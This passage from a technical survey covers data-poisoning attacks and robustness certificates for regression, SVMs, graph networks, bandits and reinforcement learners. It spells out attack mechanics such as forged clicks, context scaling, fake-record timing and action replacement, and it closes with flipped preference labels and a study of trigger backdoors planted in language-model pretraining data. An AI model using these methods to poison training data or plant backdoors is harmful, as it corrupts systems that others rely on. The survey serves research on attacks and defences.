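where T(α) depends on the distribution of the influence scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, T(1%) is about 0.027 for any large N. A significance test compares the same ratio with 1.96/√N, which shrinks as the data grow. With a million records and a ratio of 0.01, the estimate is ten standard errors from zero, but deleting 1% of the records can still reverse it. By the same reasoning, a long log doesn't protect a bandit from an attacker who can delete a fixed share of it, if two arms have similar scores and their rewards vary a lot.

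### When influence scores mislead

In the five-record log, three deletions are enough to put the target ahead, but the approximation implies that no set of deletions can. Each rival record has an influence score of 1/16 on the rival's estimate, so deleting all three should lower that estimate by 0.19. Deleting the target's zero should raise the target's estimate by 0.11. These changes add up to 0.30, which is less than the gap of 0.42.

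An exact formula shows where the error comes from. If the analyst deletes a set S of records from a least-squares or ridge regression, the weights fall by

(V − V_S)⁻¹ Σxᵢrᵢ.

The sum runs over the deleted records, rᵢ is a record's residual in the original fit (the actual reward minus the predicted one), and V_S = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ is the deleted records' contribution to V. Influence scores approximate the drop by using V⁻¹ in place of (V − V_S)⁻¹. For the rival, the exact drop after k deletions is 0.25k/(4 − k), while the approximation gives 0.25k/4. At k = 3, the exact drop is 0.75 and the approximation is 0.19.

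The error is smaller when the analyst deletes only a small share of a large dataset. In a simulation with 5,000 records, Broderick and colleagues found the approximation very good for deletions of less than 2.5%. The approximation can still fail badly for some quantities. In a more complex model that combined seven loan trials, one parameter measured how much the effect of the loans varied between countries. The approximation predicted that deleting a chosen 0.5% of the records would lower the parameter's logarithm from −2.31 to −4.07. When they refitted the model without those records, the logarithm rose to −0.15.

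A small group of records can also hide how fragile a result is. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) built a dataset in which a yes-or-no feature equals 1 for only about 1% of the records. No set of 158 deletions in this dataset can reverse the main feature's coefficient. They then made small changes to the yes-or-no feature in the other records. Deleting the 1% now reverses the main coefficient, because the regression has only these small changes from which to estimate the yes-or-no feature's coefficient. Influence scores vary smoothly with the data, so they hardly differ between the two datasets, and greedy methods find only much larger sets that reverse the main coefficient.

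Ignoring interactions causes a related problem when choosing which data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment that used influence scores to select between 500 and 5,000 training images. Networks trained on these images did worse than networks trained on randomly selected ones because the chosen sets left out entire classes.

### Proving that fewer deletions would fail

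Heuristics can't show that no smaller set exists. The exact methods of Moitra and Rohatgi and of Freund and Hopkins can, but according to Rubinstein and Hopkins, earlier methods gave no useful lower bounds in practice for datasets with four or more features.

The method first splits the effect of a deletion into the part that influence scores capture and a remainder. Sorting the scores gives the largest possible value of the first part. The remainder depends on how much V_S changes the inverse and on how long the vector Σxᵢrᵢ can be. Finding the longest sum of k vectors is itself a combinatorial problem, but an upper bound is enough, and the inner products between pairs of records provide one. With n records and d features, the method takes time proportional to n²d + n² log n, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features or deletions. Its bounds hold for any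 dataset, but they are guaranteed to be close together only if the data are well behaved.

Economists often give each category, such as a country or region, its own yes-or-no column. Deleting every record from one country leaves that column all zeros, so V − V_S no longer has an inverse. To handle this, a second version of the method processes each category's records separately and combines the results by dynamic programming. Rubinstein and Hopkins used it on 14 published regressions, including one from a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. The table shows seven of them. The true minimum number of deletions that reverses the sign lies between the values in the last two columns.

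| Regression | Records | Features | Proven lower bound | Smallest successful deletion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of growth figures | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash transfers, better-off households, period 8 | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, better-off households, period 9 | 3,769 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, period 8 | 10,781 | 18 | 119 | 224 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 |
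| Oregon, health not poor | 23,361 | 18 | 40 | 149 |
| Oregon, days of good mental health | 21,601 | 18 | 31 | 118 |

In one case the upper and lower bounds on the number of deletions are equal, so the exact minimum is five. Where the gap is largest, the upper bound is about 3.8 times the lower bound. For the growth figures, an attacker could succeed by deleting 2.8% of the records but not by deleting less than 0.7%. The slowest of the 14 calculations took just over nine minutes on one processor core. Memory was the main constraint, because the program stores several tables with one entry for every pair of records.

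The formula for the change in the weights still holds for a bandit's log, but the defender would also have to bound the exploration bonus, which rises as records are deleted, and add up deletions across arms.

### Turning training into constraints

If a classifier's training problem is convex but has no explicit solution, the attacker or defender can still find the worst attack exactly by writing the training problem's KKT conditions as constraints and using a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. A mixed-integer linear program has linear constraints and a linear objective, and some of its variables must be whole numbers, usually 0 or 1. The solver repeatedly splits the problem into cases, discards those that provably can't contain the optimum, and returns a solution with a proof that no better one exists.

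The binary variables switch constraints on and off. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, illustrate this with the task of choosing at most k features for a regression. Each coefficient βⱼ gets a binary variable sⱼ and the constraint

−Msⱼ ≤ βⱼ ≤ Msⱼ,

where M is a large constant. If sⱼ = 0, the coefficient must be 0, and if sⱼ = 1, the constraint has no effect as long as M is large enough. The sum of the sⱼ can't exceed k. The problem is NP-hard, but solvers find near-optimal solutions with hundreds or even thousands of candidate features.

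The KKT conditions of a support vector machine have the same either-or form. Each multiplier αᵢ lies between 0 and C, and the conditions require uᵢαᵢ = 0 for another unknown uᵢ ≥ 0, so uᵢ or αᵢ must be zero. A binary variable sᵢ expresses this as uᵢ ≤ Msᵢ and αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ). A second binary variable does the same at the upper limit C. The training problem then becomes a set of linear constraints, except for any products that involve the attacker's changes.

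Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this method for label flips. Their victims are graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, when only a few nodes have labels. An extremely wide neural network with a suitable training loss makes the same predictions as an SVM that compares examples through a table of similarities Q, called the neural tangent kernel. The predicted class of a test node t is the sign of

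Σyᵢαᵢ Qₜᵢ.

Flipping a label changes yᵢ, which multiplies the unknown αᵢ. Because yᵢ can only be 1 or −1, the product is either αᵢ or −αᵢ, and a few linear constraints express this exactly. Each labelled node needs one binary variable for its label and two for its training conditions, so m labelled nodes need 3m binary variables. The solver's answer is exact for an infinitely wide network and holds with high probability for a sufficiently wide one.

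Sabanayagam and colleagues solved small problems. One was a two-class citation network with 20 labelled nodes, which required 60 binary variables. The most robust architecture was guaranteed to classify 79% of the test nodes correctly after an attacker flipped any one label, compared with 23% for a network that ignored the citation links. They put the practical limit at graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, two standard citation datasets with few labelled nodes.

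These percentages are calculated as if the attacker could choose different label flips for each test node. A real attacker changes the training data once, so the same flips apply to every prediction. Adding this restriction takes one more binary variable per test node and gives much stronger guarantees. With four flips among the 20 labels, the node-by-node analysis guaranteed none of the graph networks' predictions, while the joint analysis guaranteed more than 40% of them for every graph network plotted. A bandit attacker who wants to change the choice for many contexts at once must also use one set of changes for all of them.

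Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, consider an attacker who changes features instead. The labels are now constants, so 2m binary variables are enough, but the similarities Q vary. The constraints contain the products αⱼQᵢⱼ, in which both factors can take continuous values, and no finite list of linear constraints reproduces them exactly. Gosch and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest value each similarity could reach and require only that

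αⱼQᵢⱼ(lowest) ≤ Zᵢⱼ ≤ αⱼQᵢⱼ(highest),

where Zᵢⱼ stands for the product. This lets every similarity vary separately, although in reality changing one node's features changes several of them together. The solver therefore considers a stronger attacker than the real one, and may fail to certify a prediction that is in fact safe.

The gap between the guarantees and actual attacks was small for small feature changes and grew for larger ones. The largest training sets in the two-class experiments had 80 labelled nodes, or 160 binary variables. Feature changes thus need fewer binary variables than label flips but give a less precise answer, for the same reason that editing contexts is harder to analyse than editing rewards.

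The best label flips against an SVM are much easier to compute if its setting C is small enough. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that if C times the sum of |Qᵢⱼ| over j is at most 1 for every training example i, then every multiplier equals C whatever the labels are. The attacker then has no training problem to solve, and with two classes the best strategy is to flip the labels with the largest contributions until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, finding the fewest flips that produce one particular wrong class is NP-hard, but finding the fewest that produce any wrong class takes polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the method guaranteed that some predictions would not change under 1,000 label flips. A small C makes the classifier more robust to wrong labels but may not give the best accuracy on clean data.

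### Following the training run

Networks of ordinary width trained by gradient descent do not meet such conditions. One way to certify them is to keep an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could produce, and widen it after each training step. This method can cover several kinds of attack at once. Suppose the learner trains on the whole dataset at each step and limits each record's gradient to length κ. At a given set of parameters, inserting or deleting k records then shifts the sum of the gradients by at most kκ, and replacing k records shifts it by at most 2kκ.

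However, the errors accumulate. After the first step the parameters are uncertain, which makes the gradients of the untouched records uncertain too, so the intervals grow quickly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that one such method, published by Sosnin and colleagues in 2025, gives meaningless bounds after a few steps, especially with more than two classes, and that it had been tested only on small networks.

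### Partition and vote

A defender can avoid analysing training by choosing a learner that limits what each record can affect. In a defence that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021, the defender divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose the news site divides its log into 25 partitions and trains a bandit on each. For politics readers, 17 bandits choose article A and 8 choose B. Every bandit that switches from A to B changes the margin by two votes. After four switches A still wins by 13 to 12, and after five it loses by 12 to 13. An attacker who can affect only four partitions therefore can't change the result, even by filling those four with invented records. In general, if A has n_A votes and the runner-up n_B, the guarantee covers

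⌊(n_A − n_B)/2⌋ partitions,

minus an adjustment if a tie would go to the runner-up.

How many records this amounts to depends on how the site assigns records to partitions. If it dealt them out in order, deleting the first record would move every later one to a different partition. The site can prevent this by using a fixed formula to calculate each record's partition from its contents, such as its context and article. An inserted or deleted record then affects only its own partition, so the vote above withstands any mixture of four insertions and deletions. A replacement removes a record from one partition and may add the new one to another, so the vote is only guaranteed to withstand two replacements. Editing a context can also move a record, so it counts as a replacement. Editing a reward doesn't move the record if the formula ignores rewards, so the vote withstands four reward edits.

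This guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one altered record can switch any bandit's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead use the exact number of label flips needed in each partition. If the five most vulnerable bandits that chose A need 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 flips, an attacker needs 17 flips to change the result, whereas the earlier guarantee counts only 5. With more than two options, the attacker can also move votes from A to a third option, which reduces A's lead over the runner-up by only one vote each. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is then a knapsack problem, but dynamic programming solves it quickly because the numbers are small.

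With this extra information, dividing the data into many partitions was often counterproductive. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images withstood at least 219 label flips with 10 partitions, but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the numbers were 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. These results are for strongly regularised models, which are already fairly robust. With weak regularisation, adding partitions helped at first. The improved calculation covers only label flips. Extending it to deletions would require an exact deletion audit, or at least a proven lower bound, for every partition.

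Voting also gives no protection against an attacker who changes every record a little, because this affects all the partitions. The interval method of Gosch and colleagues gives guarantees even when the attacker can slightly alter the features of every labelled node. Their overview of certificates lists methods that allow insertions and deletions for ensembles, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and differentially private learners, but none of the listed methods analyses the training of a neural network directly.

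In reinforcement learning, a vote among policies trained on separate batches protects one action in one state. If the attacker changes an action, the agent may reach states it would otherwise have avoided. A guarantee on the agent's total reward must therefore cover every sequence of states the attacker could cause.

### Additions, deletions and the best possible learner

Learning theorists study the same attacker powers from the defender's side. They ask whether any learning algorithm can succeed despite the tampering, usually requiring it to run in polynomial time. They put no limit on the attacker's computing time, so their results don't depend on how hard attacks are to find.

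An *oblivious* attacker decides how to distort the data before seeing the sample, while an *adaptive* attacker sees it first, like the bandit attacker who knows the whole log. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proved that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious attacker can also withstand the adaptive one if it collects more data and then uses only a random part of it. Seeing the full sample is of little help because the attacker doesn't know which records the algorithm will use. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) had already proved this for attackers who only add records. The newer result also covers deletions, replacements and label changes.

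For an algorithm that needs n records, the proof requires a sample on the order of n⁴, which is a trillion records when n is a thousand. Some increase is unavoidable, even if the attacker can only delete records. Suppose a learner must estimate how many of m possible values a uniform distribution can take. Against an oblivious attacker, it needs roughly √m observations, because it can estimate the number from how often values repeat. An adaptive attacker can delete the repeats, and the learner then needs roughly m observations. With a million possible values, it needs about a million observations instead of about a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

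Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare two attackers who tamper with a share η of a classifier's training examples. Under *malicious* noise, chance decides which examples the attacker may replace. Under *nasty* noise, the attacker sees the whole dataset and chooses which examples to replace. The nasty attacker can therefore delete the most useful examples and insert false ones, while the malicious attacker can, roughly speaking, only insert. With unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error proportional to η in both cases. The lowest error that a learner with a deterministic prediction rule can guarantee is typically η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. At η = 5%, these are 5.3% and 10%.

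When the learner must be fast, whether nasty noise is harder to handle than malicious noise depends on which input distributions the learner must work for. Many algorithms must work for every distribution, and Blanc and colleagues proved that nasty noise is essentially no harder for these. If a fast learner withstands malicious noise at rate η, another fast learner withstands nasty noise at the same rate, with an error higher by about η. This holds because deleting examples has the same effect as drawing the inputs from a different distribution, which the learner must already handle.

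A learner designed for one known distribution does not have this protection. Blanc and colleagues proved this by assuming, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). For any number r, they constructed a learning problem where a fast learner can withstand malicious noise at some rate η, but no fast learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

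In their construction, some examples encode a secret key, and the remaining labels look random to anyone without the key. A malicious attacker can contradict a true example about one bit of the key but can't remove that example, so the learner sees the contradiction, treats the bit as missing, and recovers the key from the other bits. A nasty attacker can replace the true examples and leave no contradiction. Because the codewords contain few 1s, the attacker can turn every 1 into a 0 with few changes, which leaves the same all-zero string for every key.

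The problem is artificial, and for many natural algorithms the gap is much smaller. Some learners' output doesn't change when the same input is added once with each label. An attacker can in effect delete an example from such a learner's data by inserting a copy with the opposite label, so replacing one example takes two insertions. Blanc and colleagues proved that if such a learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it also tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, and that the factor of two can't be improved in general.

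A bandit that uses ridge regression doesn't belong to this group. Inserting two records with the same context and rewards of 1 and −1 leaves Xᵀy unchanged but adds 2xxᵀ to V, which pulls the estimate towards zero. In the five-record log, adding such a pair to the rival's records at context 1 lowers its estimate from 0.75 to 0.50.

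## Simulated attacks on bandits and reinforcement learners

A simulation tests one attack on one learner, so it can show that the attack works but not that the learner is safe. Simulations also supply numbers that theory doesn't provide, such as how many clicks an attacker would have to forge on a real news site, and can track how a learner behaves as it keeps collecting data after the attack.

### Forged clicks on Yahoo's front page

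Ma and colleagues first tested their reward-editing attack on OFUL with synthetic data. Each of the 100 trials had five arms, contexts of ten numbers and a log of 1,000 records. The attacker picked a random target context and promoted the arm with the lowest score there. All 100 attacks succeeded. This is expected because, with around 200 varied records per arm in ten dimensions, some records always have influence at the target context, and the feasibility theorem then guarantees a solution.

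The size of the edits is more informative. Ma and colleagues divided the norm of the changes by the norm of the original rewards, and the median ratio was 0.26. This ratio measures the overall size of the changes, not the share of rewards changed, so it doesn't show that the attacker has to manipulate about 26% of the rewards, as they concluded. The ratio would be 0.26 if every reward changed by 26% of its size, or if all rewards were the same size and just under 7% of them were set to zero. In one trial, the five arms scored 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 before the attack. The attacker raised the second arm to 0.605, lowered the third and fifth to 0.604, and didn't need to change the other two.

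The Yahoo test needed a fixed set of articles, so Ma and colleagues chose a period of just over three hours on 1 May 2009 in which the same 20 articles were available. The attacker could edit the first 8,000 visits. The three target contexts were the most common one, which appeared 5,508 times among the later visits, and two others that appeared 106 times and once. For each context, the attacker promoted the article with the lowest score. After solving the relaxed problem and rounding, the attacker needed 82, 9 and 19 flips respectively, or 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the log. Every flip changed a non-click on the target article to a click.

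The largest attack would be more conspicuous than these percentages suggest, because most visitors don't click on anything. The effort ratios for the three attacks (0.572, 0.189 and 0.275) imply that the 8,000 visits contained only about 250 clicks, or roughly a dozen per article. Adding 82 clicks to a single article would raise the total for the whole page by about a third, which would be much easier to notice than nine extra clicks.

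The attacks also changed what other visitors saw. Among the later visits, the recommended article changed for 53.9%, 7.5% and 50.4% of visitors respectively. To reach a context that appeared only once, the attacker redirected half the site's traffic. This happens because each article has one list of weights for all visitors, and every Yahoo context includes the same constant 1, so a forged click tends to raise the article's estimate for everybody. On synthetic data with five arms, the median share of affected contexts fell from 43.5% to 9.0% and then 3.5% as the number of dimensions rose. (The Yahoo figures come from 163,667 later visits. The period contained 243,667 visits in all, and Ma and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 72,000.)

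Ma and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for such side effects, but they didn't test a detector. They also measured the bandit's choices only under the policy it learned from the poisoned log. A live site would soon collect genuine reactions from people who saw the promoted article, and the attacker might have to attack again before the next update.

### Changing the context when the visitor arrives

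Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, study an attacker who changes contexts as they arrive. The attacker has to act before the bandit picks an arm. The visitor then reacts according to their true context, and the bandit logs that reaction with the false context. A false context can therefore change the current choice and distort the estimates behind later ones. Someone who rewrites an old log, by contrast, already knows which article each visitor saw and how they reacted, and can choose all the changes together.

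Their scaling attack works only by distorting the estimates. Whenever LinUCB is about to pick an arm the attacker doesn't want, the attacker multiplies the context by a large number. Both parts of LinUCB's score grow in proportion to the context's length, so the bandit still picks the same arm. But the log now pairs an ordinary reward with a very long context, which implies a small reward at normal length. If at least 10% of any group of visitors would click on the target article, the attacker multiplies contexts by 2/0.1 = 20. A rival article that half the visitors click on then gets an estimate of about 0.5/20 = 0.025 for a normal visitor, well below the target's click rate of at least 0.1. Stretching the rival's contexts in the five-record log worked the same way.

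If the scaled contexts stay within the maximum length the learner assumes, the number of times LinUCB picks an unwanted arm over T rounds grows no faster than (log T)³. Garcelon and colleagues tested the attack over a million rounds on synthetic data, Jester (joke ratings) and MovieLens (film ratings). The attacker wanted the bandit to choose from a random 30% of the arms. LinUCB did so between 27% and 31% of the time without an attack and more than 98% of the time with one.

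The proof doesn't cover bandits that choose partly at random, because the attacker has to predict the next arm. The attack still worked on ε-greedy, which chose target arms at least 89.7% of the time on every dataset. Linear Thompson sampling, the contextual version of Thompson sampling, chose them more than 97% of the time on the two real datasets, but on synthetic data the attack raised their share only from 27.2% to 30.9%. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that the bandit sometimes picked a target arm by chance when the context was scaled, and that this made the target arm look worse too.

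A site could reject contexts of implausible length. The attacker can respond by capping the scaled contexts at the learner's maximum, and the attack still worked in experiments where the proof no longer applied. Some sites have an easier check. For example, the sixth number in every Yahoo context is 1, so a context with 20 in that position must be false.

### One visitor, one non-convex problem

Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls a single visitor's computer, for example through malware that edits cookies. The attacker looks for the smallest change y to that visitor's context x† that makes LinUCB pick the target arm a*:

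minimise ‖y‖ subject to scoreₐ(x† + y) + ξ ≤ score_{a*}(x† + y) for every rival a,

where ξ is a small margin. At the moment of decision, the existing log is fixed. Each score is then a linear function of the context plus a bonus that is a norm, which makes it a convex function. If the right-hand side were linear, the constraint would describe a convex set. The target's bonus spoils this, because it puts a convex function on the right as well.

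The convex relaxation drops the target arm's bonus. Any change the relaxation finds also solves the original problem, since the bonus can only help the target arm, but it misses every attack that needs the bonus to succeed. To compare the two versions, Garcelon and colleagues drew visitors from 100 contexts, picked one context at random as the target, and chose the worst arm for that context as the target arm. The table shows how often the algorithm chose the target arm, averaged over 40 runs.

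| Learner and attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| LinUCB, convex relaxation | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
| LinUCB, full problem | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| ε-greedy, full problem | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| Linear Thompson sampling, relaxation | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |

On two of the three datasets, an attacker who solved only a convex version of the problem would have failed most of the time. The full, non-convex problem takes longer to solve, but its only unknowns are the numbers in one visitor's context, so non-convexity did little to protect LinUCB. ε-greedy has no exploration bonus, so with one target arm its full problem has only linear constraints.

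The relaxation has a solution only if the target's estimated weights lie outside the convex hull of the rivals' confidence regions, roughly the space between the rivals. Garcelon and colleagues use this condition to explain the Jester result. Only 5% of Jester's arms have weights inside the hull of the others, compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the synthetic data. But the difference between 5% and 8% seems too small to fully explain success rates of 98% and 4%.

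This attack requires more total change over time than the scaling attack. The attacker has to change the visitor's context at every visit, so the total grows in proportion to the number of visits.

### False sensor readings

King and colleagues study an attacker who edits a control system's recorded states. The attacker's optimization problem contains products of unknowns, so they solve it by alternating between two convex problems. Their technique, the alternating direction method of multipliers, also adjusts a set of multipliers after each pass based on how much the constraints are violated. With a large enough penalty setting, the method converges to a stable point, but that point may not be the best attack.

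One of the two tests simulated a car's active suspension. The controller calculates a force by applying four weights to the positions and speeds of the car's body and wheel. The learner obtained weights of −0.31, −2.57, 30.52 and 2.21 from clean data. The attacker wanted −1.74, −2.53, 32.10 and 2.26, which would suit a car with a much softer spring. The poisoned data produced −1.70, −2.62, 30.80 and 2.25. The first weight moved almost all the way to its target, but the third moved less than a fifth of the way and the second moved in the wrong direction. The simulated car took slightly longer to settle after a disturbance. In the other test, on a system with random parameters, the learned policy was closer to the target and the system took much longer to stabilise.

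The false suspension data also break a law of physics, because in the dynamics that generated them the wheel's position changes at 1.06 times its recorded speed. A learner could have checked for this without knowing about the attack. King and colleagues tested no defences and list detection as future work.

### Fake records inserted at the right moment

In the 2025 fake-data paper, Zeng and colleagues let the attacker insert records with permitted rewards, for any arm, while the bandit is running. An attack succeeds if the bandit chooses the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds, and if both the number of fake records and their total deviation from the arms' true average rewards grow more slowly than T.

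The main victim is a version of UCB that scores each arm by its average reward plus 3σ√(ln t / N), where t is the current round, N is the arm's number of records and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Suppose fake records have pushed a rival's average at least 3σδ₀ below a cautious estimate of the target's, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses. The rival can win only if its bonus exceeds 3σδ₀, and this can't happen before round

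t = exp(Nδ₀²).

With δ₀ = 0.2, the bandit avoids a rival with 346 records for about a million rounds, and every 58 more records multiply that time by ten. The attacker therefore waits until a rival has ln T/δ₀² records, then inserts enough minimum-reward records to lower its average as required. If a large batch would look suspicious, the attacker can split it into small ones and calculate how long to wait between them so that the bandit doesn't return to the rival in the meantime. In both versions, the number of fake records and the number of rounds lost to rivals grow only as log T.

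Zeng and colleagues tested the attacks on ten films from MovieLens, with ratings reduced to 0 or 1 and the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time under either version. The waiting period accounts for nearly all of the other 0.32%, since it lasted 3,114 rounds (346 records for each of nine rivals). When the attacker inserted the same number of fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. Most of those records presumably arrived when the best film already had so many genuine ratings that a few fake ones made no difference.

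Attacking Thompson sampling took far fewer fake records. In a synthetic test with ten arms, little noise and average rewards between 0.45 and 0.90, about 18 fake records were enough to make it choose the worst arm in 99.99% of a million rounds.

The theorem for UCB doesn't cover the film experiment. With the experiment's settings, the theorem requires the lowest permitted reward to be at least 5.7 below the target's true average, which is impossible with ratings of 0 and 1. The experiment relies on a weaker condition that has to hold only at the moment of each injection. Even so, a target with 346 records of its own would need an average above about 0.62 for the calculations to work, so the method suits a target that people like moderately well.

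The analysis also assumes that the bandit receives genuine feedback only on the arm it chooses. But a restaurant that an app has stopped recommending may still get reviews from people who found it some other way. If these reviews arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep inserting fake ones at a steady rate too.

### Poisoning a log before deployment

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next paper, deals with targets that almost nobody likes. The attacker can insert records only into the historical log from which a bandit starts, and has no access afterwards. If the target's average is already close to the lowest permitted reward, fake ratings can't push the rivals clearly below it, so the attacker also has to promote the target.

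Let ρ be the height above the lowest reward at which the attacker wants to keep the target's average, R the width of the reward range and K the number of arms. For large T, the number of fake records is approximately

Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) ln T / ρ².

The first term counts top ratings for the target. As the bandit keeps choosing the target, genuine poor ratings dilute the fake ones, so the attacker needs enough fake ratings to last all T rounds. The second term counts minimum ratings for the rivals, each of which needs enough records to keep its exploration bonus below ρ. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ³ = 18Rσ²(K − 1) ln T / T, where the first term is exactly twice the second. The total grows in proportion to T^{2/3}(K ln T)^{1/3}. Zeng and colleagues prove that, to leading order, no attack of this kind can force UCB to choose such a target in every round with fewer fake ratings, and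 that any attack using this many must place about two thirds of them on the target.

In the MovieLens test, the target was *Glitter*, a film that 11 of 669 people had rated four stars or higher. UCB chose it in every round after deployment, in every run. The number of fake ratings needed grows more slowly than T but is still large. For ten films and a million rounds, the paper's formulas give about 90,000 fake good ratings for *Glitter* and 36,000 fake bad ones for its rivals. The genuine log in this experiment had 50 ratings, five per film.

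A site with any safeguards would flag a log like that. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their learner treats all offline data as genuine and that their results assume a small genuine log. A larger genuine log could help or hurt the attacker, because it makes averages harder to shift but also shrinks the exploration bonuses the attacker must overcome.

Preference data for language models are another kind of offline log. Although finding the right labels to flip is NP-hard in general, Yang and colleagues solved small cases quickly. They chose seven of 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset to flip, calculated how the flips would shift the training gradient, and tested whether two algorithms could recover the flips from that shift alone. A method based on lattice reduction did so in 0.69 seconds. A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the comparison most closely aligned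 with the remaining shift, took 0.00014 seconds. The policy retrained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target.

Planting the answer guarantees that a small attack exists. An attacker who starts from a desired policy has no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no attack with K flips can work. For example, none can work if the required shift is longer than √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of flip effects, which measures how strongly the flips can reinforce one another.

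### Altered transitions and actions

In reinforcement learning, an attacker may be able to change where an action leads. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) treats changes to rewards and changes to transitions as separate attacks, and Rakhsha and colleagues extended the work to attackers who can make both. They bound the attack cost from above and below for an agent that plans using a poisoned model of its environment and for one that learns from poisoned feedback as it acts. They conclude that under mild conditions an attacker can easily teach the agent any policy in either setting. When an attacker alters the environment itself, the agent's log accurately records what it experienced, so checking the log for later edits would not detect the attack.

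*Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces the arm the bandit chooses with another. The bandit receives the replacement's reward but records it under the arm it chose. Suppose the target arm earns 0.5 on average in some context and the worst arm earns 0.1. Whenever the bandit chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker plays the target with probability 0.75 and the worst arm otherwise. Every non-target arm then appears to earn 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4 on average, so the target looks best.

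This attacker can't invent rewards, so it needs an arm worse than the target. If every context has such an arm, the number of replacements against LinUCB grows no faster than the square of log T. In tests with ten arms on synthetic data, LinUCB chose the target in about 8,700 of a million rounds without the attack and about 981,000 with it.

### What the attackers knew and which defences they faced

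Most of these attackers know the learner's algorithm and settings, and often the whole log. Liu and Lai tested how much this matters with another attacker that knows neither the arms' true weights nor the bandit's algorithm. It still sees every context, choice and reward, and needs to know roughly how much better the target is than the worst arm. It estimates the weights during the attack, and the bound on the number of replacements rises to the cube of log T. Across three learners and three datasets, the share of rounds in which the bandit chose the target fell by 1 to 13 percentage points. The lowest share was 82.5%, for linear Thompson sampling on MovieLens.

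In practice, an attacker needs more than knowledge of the learner. In the film experiments, every film has a fixed average and the simulation draws each rating independently, whereas real audiences change their minds and influence one another. The set of arms also stays the same for up to a million rounds. Yahoo added new articles to its pool and removed old ones, so a slow attack might end up promoting an article that has already been removed. The experiments also don't measure how likely a site would be to notice an attack.

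Nearly all the victims were standard algorithms without defences. The closest to an exception is Exp4, which Garcelon and colleagues included in a test of reward attacks. Exp4 has performance guarantees even when rewards follow no fixed pattern, but they concern only the rewards it observes, which the attacker can change. In one version of the attack, the attacker replaces the reward of every unwanted arm with random noise around zero, so the target arm has the best observed rewards. On synthetic data, all four algorithms in the test, including Exp4, then chose the target arm more than 97.8% of the time.

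Garcelon and colleagues consider this attack hard to detect without prior knowledge, because the false rewards look like those of an unpopular arm. A learner that already has data on each arm could compare the old averages with the new ones. This would work less well against the 2026 attack on historical logs, which poisons the old data.

Liu and Lai list several bandit algorithms designed to withstand tampering, including RobustBandit for poisoned rewards and contexts and MOUCB for poisoned actions, but they leave defences against their own attack to future work. According to Zeng and colleagues, the guarantees of robust algorithms typically assume a weaker attacker, who must choose the tampering before seeing which arm the learner picks. They also mention a defence by Zuo (2024) that smooths the learner's responses, but its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds even without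 an attack.

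## Experiments on neural networks and language models

Nobody knows how to compute the smallest successful attack on a large language model. No formula gives the result of the model's training, and the exact certificates for support vector machines and extremely wide networks don't apply to it. To find the smallest attack, an attacker would have to retrain the model for every candidate. In published experiments, attackers solve a much simpler problem or don't optimise at all, and they still often succeed.

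### Inserting documents into training text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

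The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents. Extra runs used larger or smaller amounts of clean text. The researchers repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

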